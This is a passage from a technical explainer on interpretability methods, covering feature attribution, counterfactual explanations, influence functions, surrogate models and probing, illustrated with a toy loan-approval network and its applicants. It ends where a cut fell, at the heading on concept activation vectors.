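Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. The basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + b_j}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the layer below, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them and $b_j$ is the bias. Each unit below gets relevance in proportion to what it supplied, and the total is supposed to stay the same from layer to layer.

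B's score of 0.5 is the output bias of 1 minus 0.5 from the hidden unit, so the bias gets a relevance of 1 and the hidden unit gets −0.5. The hidden unit's own total was $1 - 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.5$, so income gets $(-0.3/0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.3$ and savings get 0.2, which is sensible. For A, the hidden unit contributed nothing, so the output bias gets the whole score, and income and savings both get 0. Other versions of LRP use different rules, particularly for biases.

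DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences from a baseline instead of the raw score. From the baseline to A, the total going into the hidden unit falls by 1.5 and the unit's output falls by 1, a ratio of 2/3. DeepLIFT applies this ratio to both inputs and gets (2/3, 1/3), the same result as integrated gradients.

The two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that compute the same function in different ways:

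$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, so it lacks implementation invariance. LRP lacks it too. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP has the property. An applicant has good reason to want this property, because two banks that make identical decisions should give identical reasons. A developer studying how one particular network works may not want it.

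Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small sets of weights across them. Each set produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last convolutional layer and combines them:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

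Here $y$ is the score for a class such as "dog", $A^k_{uv}$ is the value of map $k$ at one grid position, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of map $k$ on the score. Suppose two maps have weights of 0.8 and −0.3. Where their values are 2 and 1, the heatmap shows $1.6 - 0.3 = 1.3$. Where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.9, which the ReLU sets to 0. The software then stretches the grid over the picture, so the heatmap shows regions rather than individual pixels. The loan model has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM cannot be used for A.

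### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) samples inputs near the one in question, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. For A it looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w_0 - w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2\big)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

where each $z$ is an imaginary applicant, $\pi(z)$ is larger for applicants more like A, and $\Omega(w)$ is a penalty that keeps the formula simple. The attributions are $w_1$ and $w_2$.

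Anyone using LIME has to choose how far from A to sample. The model is flat wherever income and savings total more than 1, and the nearest point where they don't is $0.5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35, away from A. If every sample is closer than that, all the scores are 1 and LIME returns (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the samples aren't guaranteed to reach beyond a flat region.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) draws LIME's samples from a normal distribution centred on the input. With many samples and no penalty, each weight then equals the average slope across the samples. For the loan model, that is the share of samples that fall below the cap. In the table, the formula also applies to the negative incomes and savings that wide sampling produces.

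| Standard deviation of the samples | Share below the cap | LIME weights for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | (0.0002, 0.0002) |
| 0.32 | 13% | (0.13, 0.13) |
| 0.5 | 24% | (0.24, 0.24) |
| 1 | 36% | (0.36, 0.36) |

The second row uses the same spread as Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, though their data were scaled differently. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, would give the same numbers as this version of LIME. The weights for income and savings are equal in every row, so LIME would not rank A's income above A's savings at any spread.

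### One applicant, several questions

None of these results comes from an error in calculation. The methods give different numbers because they answer different questions.

| Method | Result for A (income, savings) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | Would slightly more or less of either change the score? |
| Occlusion | (0.5, 0) | How far would the score fall if A lost one of them completely? |
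| Shapley values | (0.75, 0.25) | How much does each add, averaged over both orders of adding them? |
| Integrated gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | How much does each add if both grow from zero in proportion? |
| LRP, basic rule | (0, 0) | Which parts of the network supplied the final number? |
| LIME | From (0, 0) to (0.36, 0.36) in the examples above | Which linear formula best fits the scores of similar applicants? |

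If A is thinking of spending all the savings before applying, occlusion gives the useful answer that this would not change the score. It would be wrong to read the Shapley value of 0.25 as how much the score would drop without the savings. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports a related problem, which is that Shapley values can rank inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. An input is relevant in this sense if it belongs to a set of inputs that could serve as the reason for the prediction. A's income is enough for the full score whatever the savings are, so the savings are roughly irrelevant in this sense, but they still get a quarter of the credit. Defenders of Shapley values could fairly reply that sharing credit and finding sufficient reasons are different tasks.

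### Compared with whom?

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method. Suppose the loan officer wants to know why A scored higher than B. With B as the baseline, the difference to divide is 0.5, and Shapley values and integrated gradients no longer disagree. Both assign 0.35 to income and 0.15 to savings.

The two refusal letters that Regulation B would let the bank send to applicant B also differ only in their baseline. One compares B with the average of people who only just passed, and the other with the average of all applicants. With either baseline, both methods reproduce the shortfalls behind the corresponding letter, so savings come first in one and income in the other.

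For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gets a score near zero from the model, such as a black image. But their formula gives zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baseline, so black pixels get none, even when they show a black cat that the model is identifying.

Users of SHAP usually compare an applicant with a collection of people instead of a single baseline, and they must decide what it means for an input to be absent. They can fill the gap with values from other applicants, even if the combination is unrealistic, or use only values that fit what is known about this applicant. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two options always agree only if the inputs are statistically independent. Suppose everyone's savings were exactly half their income, as A's are. Under the first option, the model would have to score people with high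 incomes and no savings, even though no such people exist. Under the second, A's income and savings would each reveal the other, so each would get half the credit, even if the bank's model ignored savings.

### Sanity checks

Researchers used to judge heatmaps largely by how sensible they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how unreliable that is by deliberately breaking networks and checking whether the heatmaps changed. In one test they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other they trained new networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. A method that describes what a network has learned should give very different results after either change. They measured how similar the maps were before and after on several kinds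 of network, including Inception v3, a large image classifier.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same. This popular variant of the gradient method discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, which produces cleaner pictures. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained network. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed.

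With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible. This is because the formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, which preserves shapes from the picture. An analyst looking only at the heatmap could mistake a randomized network for a working one.

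Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had biased the tests. If an image contains a single handwritten digit, even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, so a correct map could highlight the digit for both the random and the trained network. They designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side and trained a network to name the object in only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test.

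Their evidence is mainly a set of example heatmaps, and it doesn't change the finding that guided backpropagation's maps of ordinary pictures hardly depend on what the network has learned. But they are right that a method that fails on one task may still work on others. They also concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. A heatmap that passes depends on the network in some way, but it may not be faithful. Researchers still use the test for newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to an image classifier built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

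### Disagreement and impossibility

Methods also disagree on real data. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. It is hardly surprising after A's results, but it lets a bank that can choose its method partly choose which reasons it gives.

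Bilodeau and colleagues went beyond disagreement and proved a limit on what some attributions can reveal. They wanted to know whether a user could work out from an attribution how the model responds to changes near the input. For example, would a higher income raise the score or lower it? Does a watermark on an x-ray affect the diagnosis? The user has a rule for deciding between two possible behaviours. Sensitivity is the rule's probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its probability of not reporting it when the first is present, both for the least favourable model. For any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do,

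$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule that relies on these attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the model could be any function in a rich class, such as the functions ReLU networks can compute.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose an applicant has an income of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, and the baseline is an income of 0 with a score of 0. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.5. One model sets the score equal to the income. Another climbs to 0.75 at an income of 0.25 and then falls steadily, passing through 0.5 at an income of 0.5. Both give the same attribution, but a pay rise would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any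 two local behaviours, because a function can always bend somewhere between the baseline and the input to produce the required total.

Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That claim is broader than the theorem, which doesn't cover plain gradients. Plain gradients lack completeness but reliably detect the effect of a sufficiently small change.

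Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a guarantee that holds for even the least favourable model is a lot to ask. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each network they took 20 test cases and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the model responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The results for tables are more worrying, because one dataset concerned credit approval, whereas the image tests changed single pixels and few people read a heatmap to learn about one pixel.

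### What defenders say

Defenders have mostly answered in general terms, without disputing the proof. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have defined perfectly what it measures. It accepts many of the criticisms, but mainly as guidance for research rather than as reasons to stop using the methods.

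A more specific defence is that SHAP and integrated gradients do what they are defined to do, which is to divide the difference between the model's outputs for an input and a baseline among the input's features. The theorem shows that people shouldn't use this division to answer a different question, but they do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

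Attributions can also be useful as clues for developers, who can investigate the model, unlike a refused applicant who has only the letter. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave, several atoms in one molecule got identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. That looked wrong, so they examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine atom information with bond information.

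Other researchers have studied when attributions are informative. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single inputs fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it makes the set of models that could have produced it less complex. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if its slopes are known to be gentle and to change slowly. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

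Their other remedy is to state how far an explanation holds. A learns very little from a gradient of (0, 0), because the score might drop sharply just beyond that point. If the bank adds that the score stays flat for any change smaller than 0.35, A knows that spending 0.3 of the savings won't lower the score. To answer such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with changed inputs. They calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a group of ten pixels affects it. For a model with two inputs, a few runs would be enough.

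### Attribution now, and for language models

Most of these methods date from before 2018, and the main ones are still current. Günther and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients among the most prominent explanation methods, and Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey covers the same four along with Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT. SHAP is especially popular for tabular data. These lists are a better guide to research than to what companies use, for which there is much less evidence.

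Every choice in attribution is harder with large language models. The inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), the output is a whole passage instead of one score, and removing words from a prompt may change its meaning entirely. Many companies also let outsiders use their models only through an interface that hides the gradients. Attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly a transformer draws on each token at each step, can mislead as attributions because a word can also influence the output by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection about an earlier type of language network, and it applies to transformers too.

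Methods that only change the prompt and observe the answer need no access to a model's internal workings, unlike attribution graphs, which trace influence through features inside the network. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts LIME in this way. Its method, gSMILE, removes or alters words in a prompt, measures how far the distribution of answers moves, and fits a linear formula that gives each word a weight. Dehghani applied it to GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

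Dehghani reports that the attributions are robust and "human-aligned". Agreement with people's expectations is evidence that the attributions are plausible, but a model may react to words no person would have picked. The tests were also small. She measured stability on ten prompts and reported how closely the linear formula matched each model's behaviour for a single prompt, "What is the meaning of life?"

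## Counterfactuals, examples and simpler stand-in models

An attribution might show applicant B that savings counted against them more than income did, but not how much B would have to save. Other post-hoc methods explain the model without scoring its inputs. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of B's application that the bank would have approved. An example-based explanation presents past cases, and a surrogate is a simpler model that approximates the original.

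### The nearest approval

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactuals for people who want to understand, contest or change a decision without studying the model. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. If B's letter said that savings of 0.5 would have been enough, and B already had that much across two accounts, B would know that the bank had missed one of the accounts.

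To find a counterfactual, the software holds the model's weights fixed and searches for a new input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y'$ is the desired score, and $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs. $\lambda$ sets how much reaching the target score matters relative to staying close to $x$. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. Searches from different random starting points may find different answers, which the bank can offer as alternatives.

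B has an income of 0.3 and savings of 0.2, and the target is 0.8. If $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance (the sum of the squared changes), the best change adds $0.3\lambda/(2\lambda + 1)$ to each input.

| $\lambda$ | Added to each input | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| 100 | 0.149 | 0.799 |

The amount approaches 0.15, which would give B an income of 0.45 and savings of 0.35. But every score in the table still results in a refusal, so the bank has to round the amount up and check the result with the model before putting it in a letter.

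### How to measure distance

Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance. It adds up the absolute changes, each divided by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much that input typically varies between people:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose the MAD is 0.2 for income and 0.3 for savings. Adding 0.3 to savings then gives a distance of 1, adding 0.3 to income gives 1.5, and adding 0.15 to each gives 1.25, so the method changes only savings. Minimizing this distance tends to change few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to put into a sentence.

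"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" compares distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-test score. For each of five students, it looks for the smallest change to these inputs that would have produced an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance, and race restricted to its two valid values, some answers were absurd, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6. With a distance scaled by each input's median absolute deviation (MAD), the earlier grades stayed the same. The white students' counterfactuals then changed only the test score, while those of both Black students also changed their race to white.

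No student can act on that, but it is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. A student whose letter doesn't mention race still can't conclude that race was irrelevant. The white students' counterfactuals did not change race, even though the same network used it.

### What B can change

No general measure of distance takes B's circumstances into account. If B's wage is fixed, savings alone must rise by 0.3, to 0.5, even though adding 0.15 to each input is the smaller change in Euclidean distance. Someone who can work longer hours but has high rent may find it easier to raise income. Wachter and colleagues accept that the nearest counterfactual may not be the most helpful, and suggest offering several and considering which inputs the person can change, which the bank could find out by asking B.

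Changing one input may change another, but their definition holds the others constant. If B saves half of any extra income, raising income by 0.2 also raises savings by 0.1, and B reaches the threshold. They chose not to model such effects because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. Leaving them out is reasonable if B only wants to check the letter for errors, but it is a weakness if B is making plans. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) separates these two purposes. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan needs a contrastive explanation, while one who asks what to do next needs a set of actions, whose results may depend partly on chance. Researchers call advice on how to get a better outcome algorithmic recourse.

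Good advice can also go out of date when applicants compete for a limited resource, a problem studied in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026). Suppose the bank can fund 100 loans and the hundredth-best applicant scores 0.8. If another 30 people follow the bank's advice and reach 0.8, the bank has to raise the threshold, and it may refuse B again although the model hasn't changed. Jabbari's method chooses who receives advice and what score they should aim for. In the experiments, personal targets could make the advice more likely to hold, but applicants also had to do more to reach them.

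### Approval without better credit

A change that flips the decision doesn't necessarily make B more likely to repay. The model may favour savings because past borrowers with savings repaid more often. Savings might have helped them keep up payments when they lost wages, in which case saving another 0.3 would make B a safer borrower. Or careful people might be more likely both to save and to repay, in which case a gift from a relative could get B approved without making B any more careful. The model gives B the same score in both cases, so the score doesn't show which explanation is right.

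*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) criticises existing methods for typically optimising only the prediction. It proposes designing the model and the advice together, so that the recommended actions improve people's real qualifications. It reports that this reduces the incentive to game the model and makes predictions more accurate. The bank would need to know what causes people to repay, which records of past loans alone may not reveal. This matters to B too, because a loan B can't afford could leave B worse off than a refusal.

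### Tracing an output to its training examples

Some counterfactuals change the training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so they estimated the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

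Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits example $z$. Its gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters. Removing $z$ from $n$ examples changes the parameters by about

$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta)$$

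and the influence of $z$ on a test case is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Removing $z$ changes the loss on the test case by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$, so a negative influence means that including $z$ lowered that loss. Some authors reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

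A model with one parameter is enough to check the first formula. Suppose ten past borrowers had the same figures as B and eight of them repaid. The model estimates the chance of repayment as the fraction who repaid, so $\theta = 0.8$. With a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted, $H$ is 1 and the gradient for a defaulter is 0.8. The formula gives an increase of 0.08 when one defaulter is removed, for a new estimate of 0.88. The exact new estimate is 8/9, or about 0.889, because eight of the remaining nine borrowers repaid.

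Koh and Liang also tested logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, and found that the estimated influence of a training image closely matched the measured effect of removing it. They took the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one test case, removed each in turn and retrained the model. Some correctly labeled training images were harmful. The model treated one image of a 7 as so different from the 7 in the test image that training on it made the correct answer less likely.

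### Why influence functions are fragile in deep networks

The formula assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually have many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching one. The Hessian $H$ may then have no inverse. Even if it does, $H$ has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so software has to approximate it.

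In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the estimates with actual retraining. They started with networks small enough to calculate $H$ exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but only 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates were also less accurate for deeper networks, and their accuracy varied with the test case.

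In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied that most of the mismatch arises because influence functions and retraining measure different things. Retraining from scratch starts with new random weights and may end at a different low point. To make $H$ invertible, software adds a small constant, which in effect penalises moving far from the trained weights. If the original training stopped early, retraining also shows the effect of training for longer. These differences outweighed the errors in the calculation itself, by a factor of at least ten for most networks.

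According to Bae and colleagues, influence functions approximate what would happen if a developer removed an example while keeping the network's weights and its other predictions close to what they were. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for language models. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the original version of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

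Their defence helps a developer looking for mislabelled records, because a record with unexpectedly large influence is worth checking under either interpretation. It doesn't help a past borrower who wants to know how the bank's model would have turned out without their data, since that is a question about retraining.

### Training-data attribution in 2025 and 2026

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) made a striking advance by studying how training data affects one specific model instead of all the models that the same data could produce. They fix the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, so that retraining always gives the same result. They then work back through every step of training to calculate exactly how the output responds to the weight given to each training example.

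They tested MAGIC by removing random sets of 1% of the training data. For an image classifier, the predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Many standard procedures don't, although developers can often adapt them. The method is also hard to scale to many outputs, which is why Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) left it out of their comparison in *Under the Influence*.

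Sindlinger and colleagues tested faster approximations on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. They trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. Then they took the test sentences that only the first model got right and checked whether the influence estimates ranked the removed sentences highly. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while keyword search scored 100%.

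Facts were harder, with at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences that one method ranked highest mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. Those sentences may still have affected the output, so the estimates weren't necessarily wrong. But they would be little use to a reader who wants to know where a model learned that Paris is the capital of France. The test models were also very small by current standards, and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text.

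Other work from 2026 is similarly cautious. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing a large language model's training data. Checking such estimates takes a lot of computing; the retraining experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) propose their own attribution method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, but still call the task "a fundamental open problem".

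*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge data attribution methods by how well they help developers make pretraining decisions. That is a sensible test for developers but doesn't cover disputes. If a publisher demands payment because its articles influenced a model, each side could look for a method that supports its claim. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns about this kind of selection and argues that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view.

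### Similar past cases

The bank can also show a loan officer similar past applicants without claiming that they influenced the model. It can find them by comparing the values of a network's hidden units instead of the applicants' original figures. In the loan model, the hidden unit has a value of 0.5 for B. Suppose the bank has records of two earlier applicants.

| Past applicant | Income | Savings | Distance from B in the original figures | Hidden unit | Distance from B in the hidden unit |
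|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0 |

C's input data is more similar to B's than D's is, but the model can't distinguish B from D, who has no savings. Neighbours in the internal space therefore show which cases the model treats as alike. In a deep network, the neighbours can also depend on which layer the analyst chooses.

A training example can closely resemble an input yet have little influence on the model's prediction for it. Koh and Liang showed that nearest neighbours in the original input space miss much of the effect of training, because distance ignores how badly the model fits an example and how strongly the other examples resist a change in the model. Distance between hidden-unit activations ignores these factors too.

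The nearest neighbours may also be nearly identical to each other, in which case the officer learns little from seeing five of them. ProtoDash, a method for choosing representative examples, avoids such repetition. It gives each past applicant $j$ a weight $w_j$ of zero or more, and looks for a small set of applicants that maximises

$$\sum_j w_j s_j - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} w_j w_k K_{jk}$$

where $s_j$ is the similarity of applicant $j$ to the current applicant and $K_{jk}$ is the similarity between two past applicants. It adds one person at a time. Suppose two past applicants have identical figures and a similarity of 0.9 to the current one, while a third has a similarity of 0.8 to the current applicant and 0.5 to the other two. ProtoDash picks one of the identical pair first and gives it a weight of 0.9. Adding the other would then gain $0.9 - 1 \times 0.9 = 0$ per unit of weight, while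 adding the third would gain $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.35$, so it picks the third.

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) recommends ProtoDash for a loan officer who wants to check an approval against similar applicants who were also approved. In *AI Explainability 360* (2022), the same group matches it to the question "Do similar inputs produce the same decision?" Approved cases alone can't answer that, so the officer should also see similar applicants whom the model refused. Even then, the examples show more about the applicants than about the model's calculations, unless the bank measures similarity using the network's internal representations. Prototype networks compare inputs with stored examples as part of their own calculation.

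### Trees that imitate a network

A bank executive may want an overview of the whole model, which a global surrogate can give by imitating the model over its full range of inputs. LIME, by contrast, fits a simple formula around one input. To build a global surrogate by distillation, an analyst runs the original model on many inputs and trains a small decision tree to predict its outputs instead of the true results.

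The agreement between surrogate and original is its fidelity. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the share of $n$ test cases on which the surrogate $g$ and the model's decision $f$ agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (2020) distinguishes fidelity from predictivity, which is agreement with the true labels.

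A simpler model that predicts better after learning from a neural network doesn't necessarily work like the network. Arya and colleagues describe a semiconductor manufacturing case in which a method called ProfWeight transferred information from an accurate neural network to a decision tree, improving the tree's performance by about 13%. Engineers acted on the tree's most important inputs, and the number of wafers that met the specification rose by 1.3%.

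Fidelity also depends on the test cases. The rule "approve if income is at least 0.5" gives the right decision for both A and B, so its fidelity on those two is 100%. But the rule refuses an applicant with an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.9, to whom the model gives a score of 1. If applicants were spread evenly over incomes and savings from 0 to 1, the rule would agree with the model 73% of the time. If everyone's savings were half their income, as A's are, it would agree about 97% of the time, because savings could then be predicted almost entirely from income. An executive who saw only the 97% might conclude that the bank ignores savings, and the rule would wrongly predict refusals if the bank began to attract retired people with low incomes and large savings.

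### Rules extracted layer by layer

Distillation needs only the model's outputs, while other methods extract rules from the units inside it. DeepRED was one of the first to do this for networks with many layers. According to *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), DeepRED describes each layer in terms of the one before and then merges the results into rules about the inputs.

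In the loan model, the first step would find that the bank approves when the hidden unit is at most 0.2. The second step would look for rules on income and savings that predict when the unit is at most 0.2, and the last would substitute those rules into the approval rule. In a deep network, each condition on a unit leads to several conditions on the layer below, and each of those leads to several more. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the running time of DeepRED can therefore grow exponentially. REM-D, an improved version, merges rules earlier and produces smaller rule sets with higher fidelity, but its running time can also grow exponentially.

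The second step has a problem even in the loan model. The exact condition is that income and savings total at least 0.8, but an ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, so it can only approximate the condition with rules such as "income at least 0.4 and savings at least 0.4". The table uses evenly spaced rules of this kind and the same even spread of applicants.

| Number of rules | Fidelity | Savings the rules require from B at an income of 0.3 |
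|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.6 |
| 9 | 96% | 0.5 |

Three rules might be enough for an executive, but B would get seriously bad advice from them, since savings of 0.5 are enough. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method whose complete rule list always agrees with the network. Readers may need a shorter list, and in the paper's experiments the first few rules captured most of the agreement. The overall percentage doesn't show whether those few rules cover B's case, so the bank should take the figures in B's letter from the model itself.

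## Concepts, features and circuits inside a network

The loan model's one hidden unit measures how far an applicant's income and savings fall short of 1. The units of a deep network have no such clear meaning, so researchers run experiments on them. They study activations, the values that units take for a given input, and look for concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "striped" or "written in Spanish".

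### Looking at single units

Feature visualisation searches for the input that activates a unit most strongly:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for input $x$. For an image network, the software starts with random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the activation. For the loan model, the input with the highest activation is an applicant with no income and no savings. This correctly suggests that the unit responds to a lack of money, but it doesn't show that the unit switches off once the total reaches 1.

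Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe a well-known picture that earlier researchers generated for the class "dumbbell". It included an arm holding the dumbbell, which suggests the network had learned to associate the two. Researchers studying language models usually collect, rather than generate, inputs that activate a unit, in the form of passages of text.

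The viewer still has to decide what the picture or the passages have in common. Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes its names from images in which people have already outlined and labelled objects, textures and colours. It compares the area where a unit is highly active, $A$, with the area that shows a concept, $C$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

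If a unit is highly active on 100 pixels and a dog covers 150, with 50 pixels in common, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The software calculates this score across the whole collection and names the unit after the best-matching concept. It can find only concepts that somebody has labelled, and it misses any concept that the network spreads over several units.

### Probing classifiers

A probing classifier, or probe, uses the activations of a whole layer. An analyst runs the network on inputs with and without some property, records the layer's activations, and trains a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the layer contains enough information to predict the property. When Kim and colleagues trained probes on image networks, colour probes were accurate at every layer, while object probes did better in later layers.

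An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. Suppose part-time workers tend to have lower incomes. A probe on the loan model's hidden unit could then predict fairly well who works part-time, even though the model has no input for working hours and gives part-time and full-time applicants with the same finances the same score. The probe has found a correlation, so to get causal evidence, the analyst has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

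### Testing with concept activation vectors

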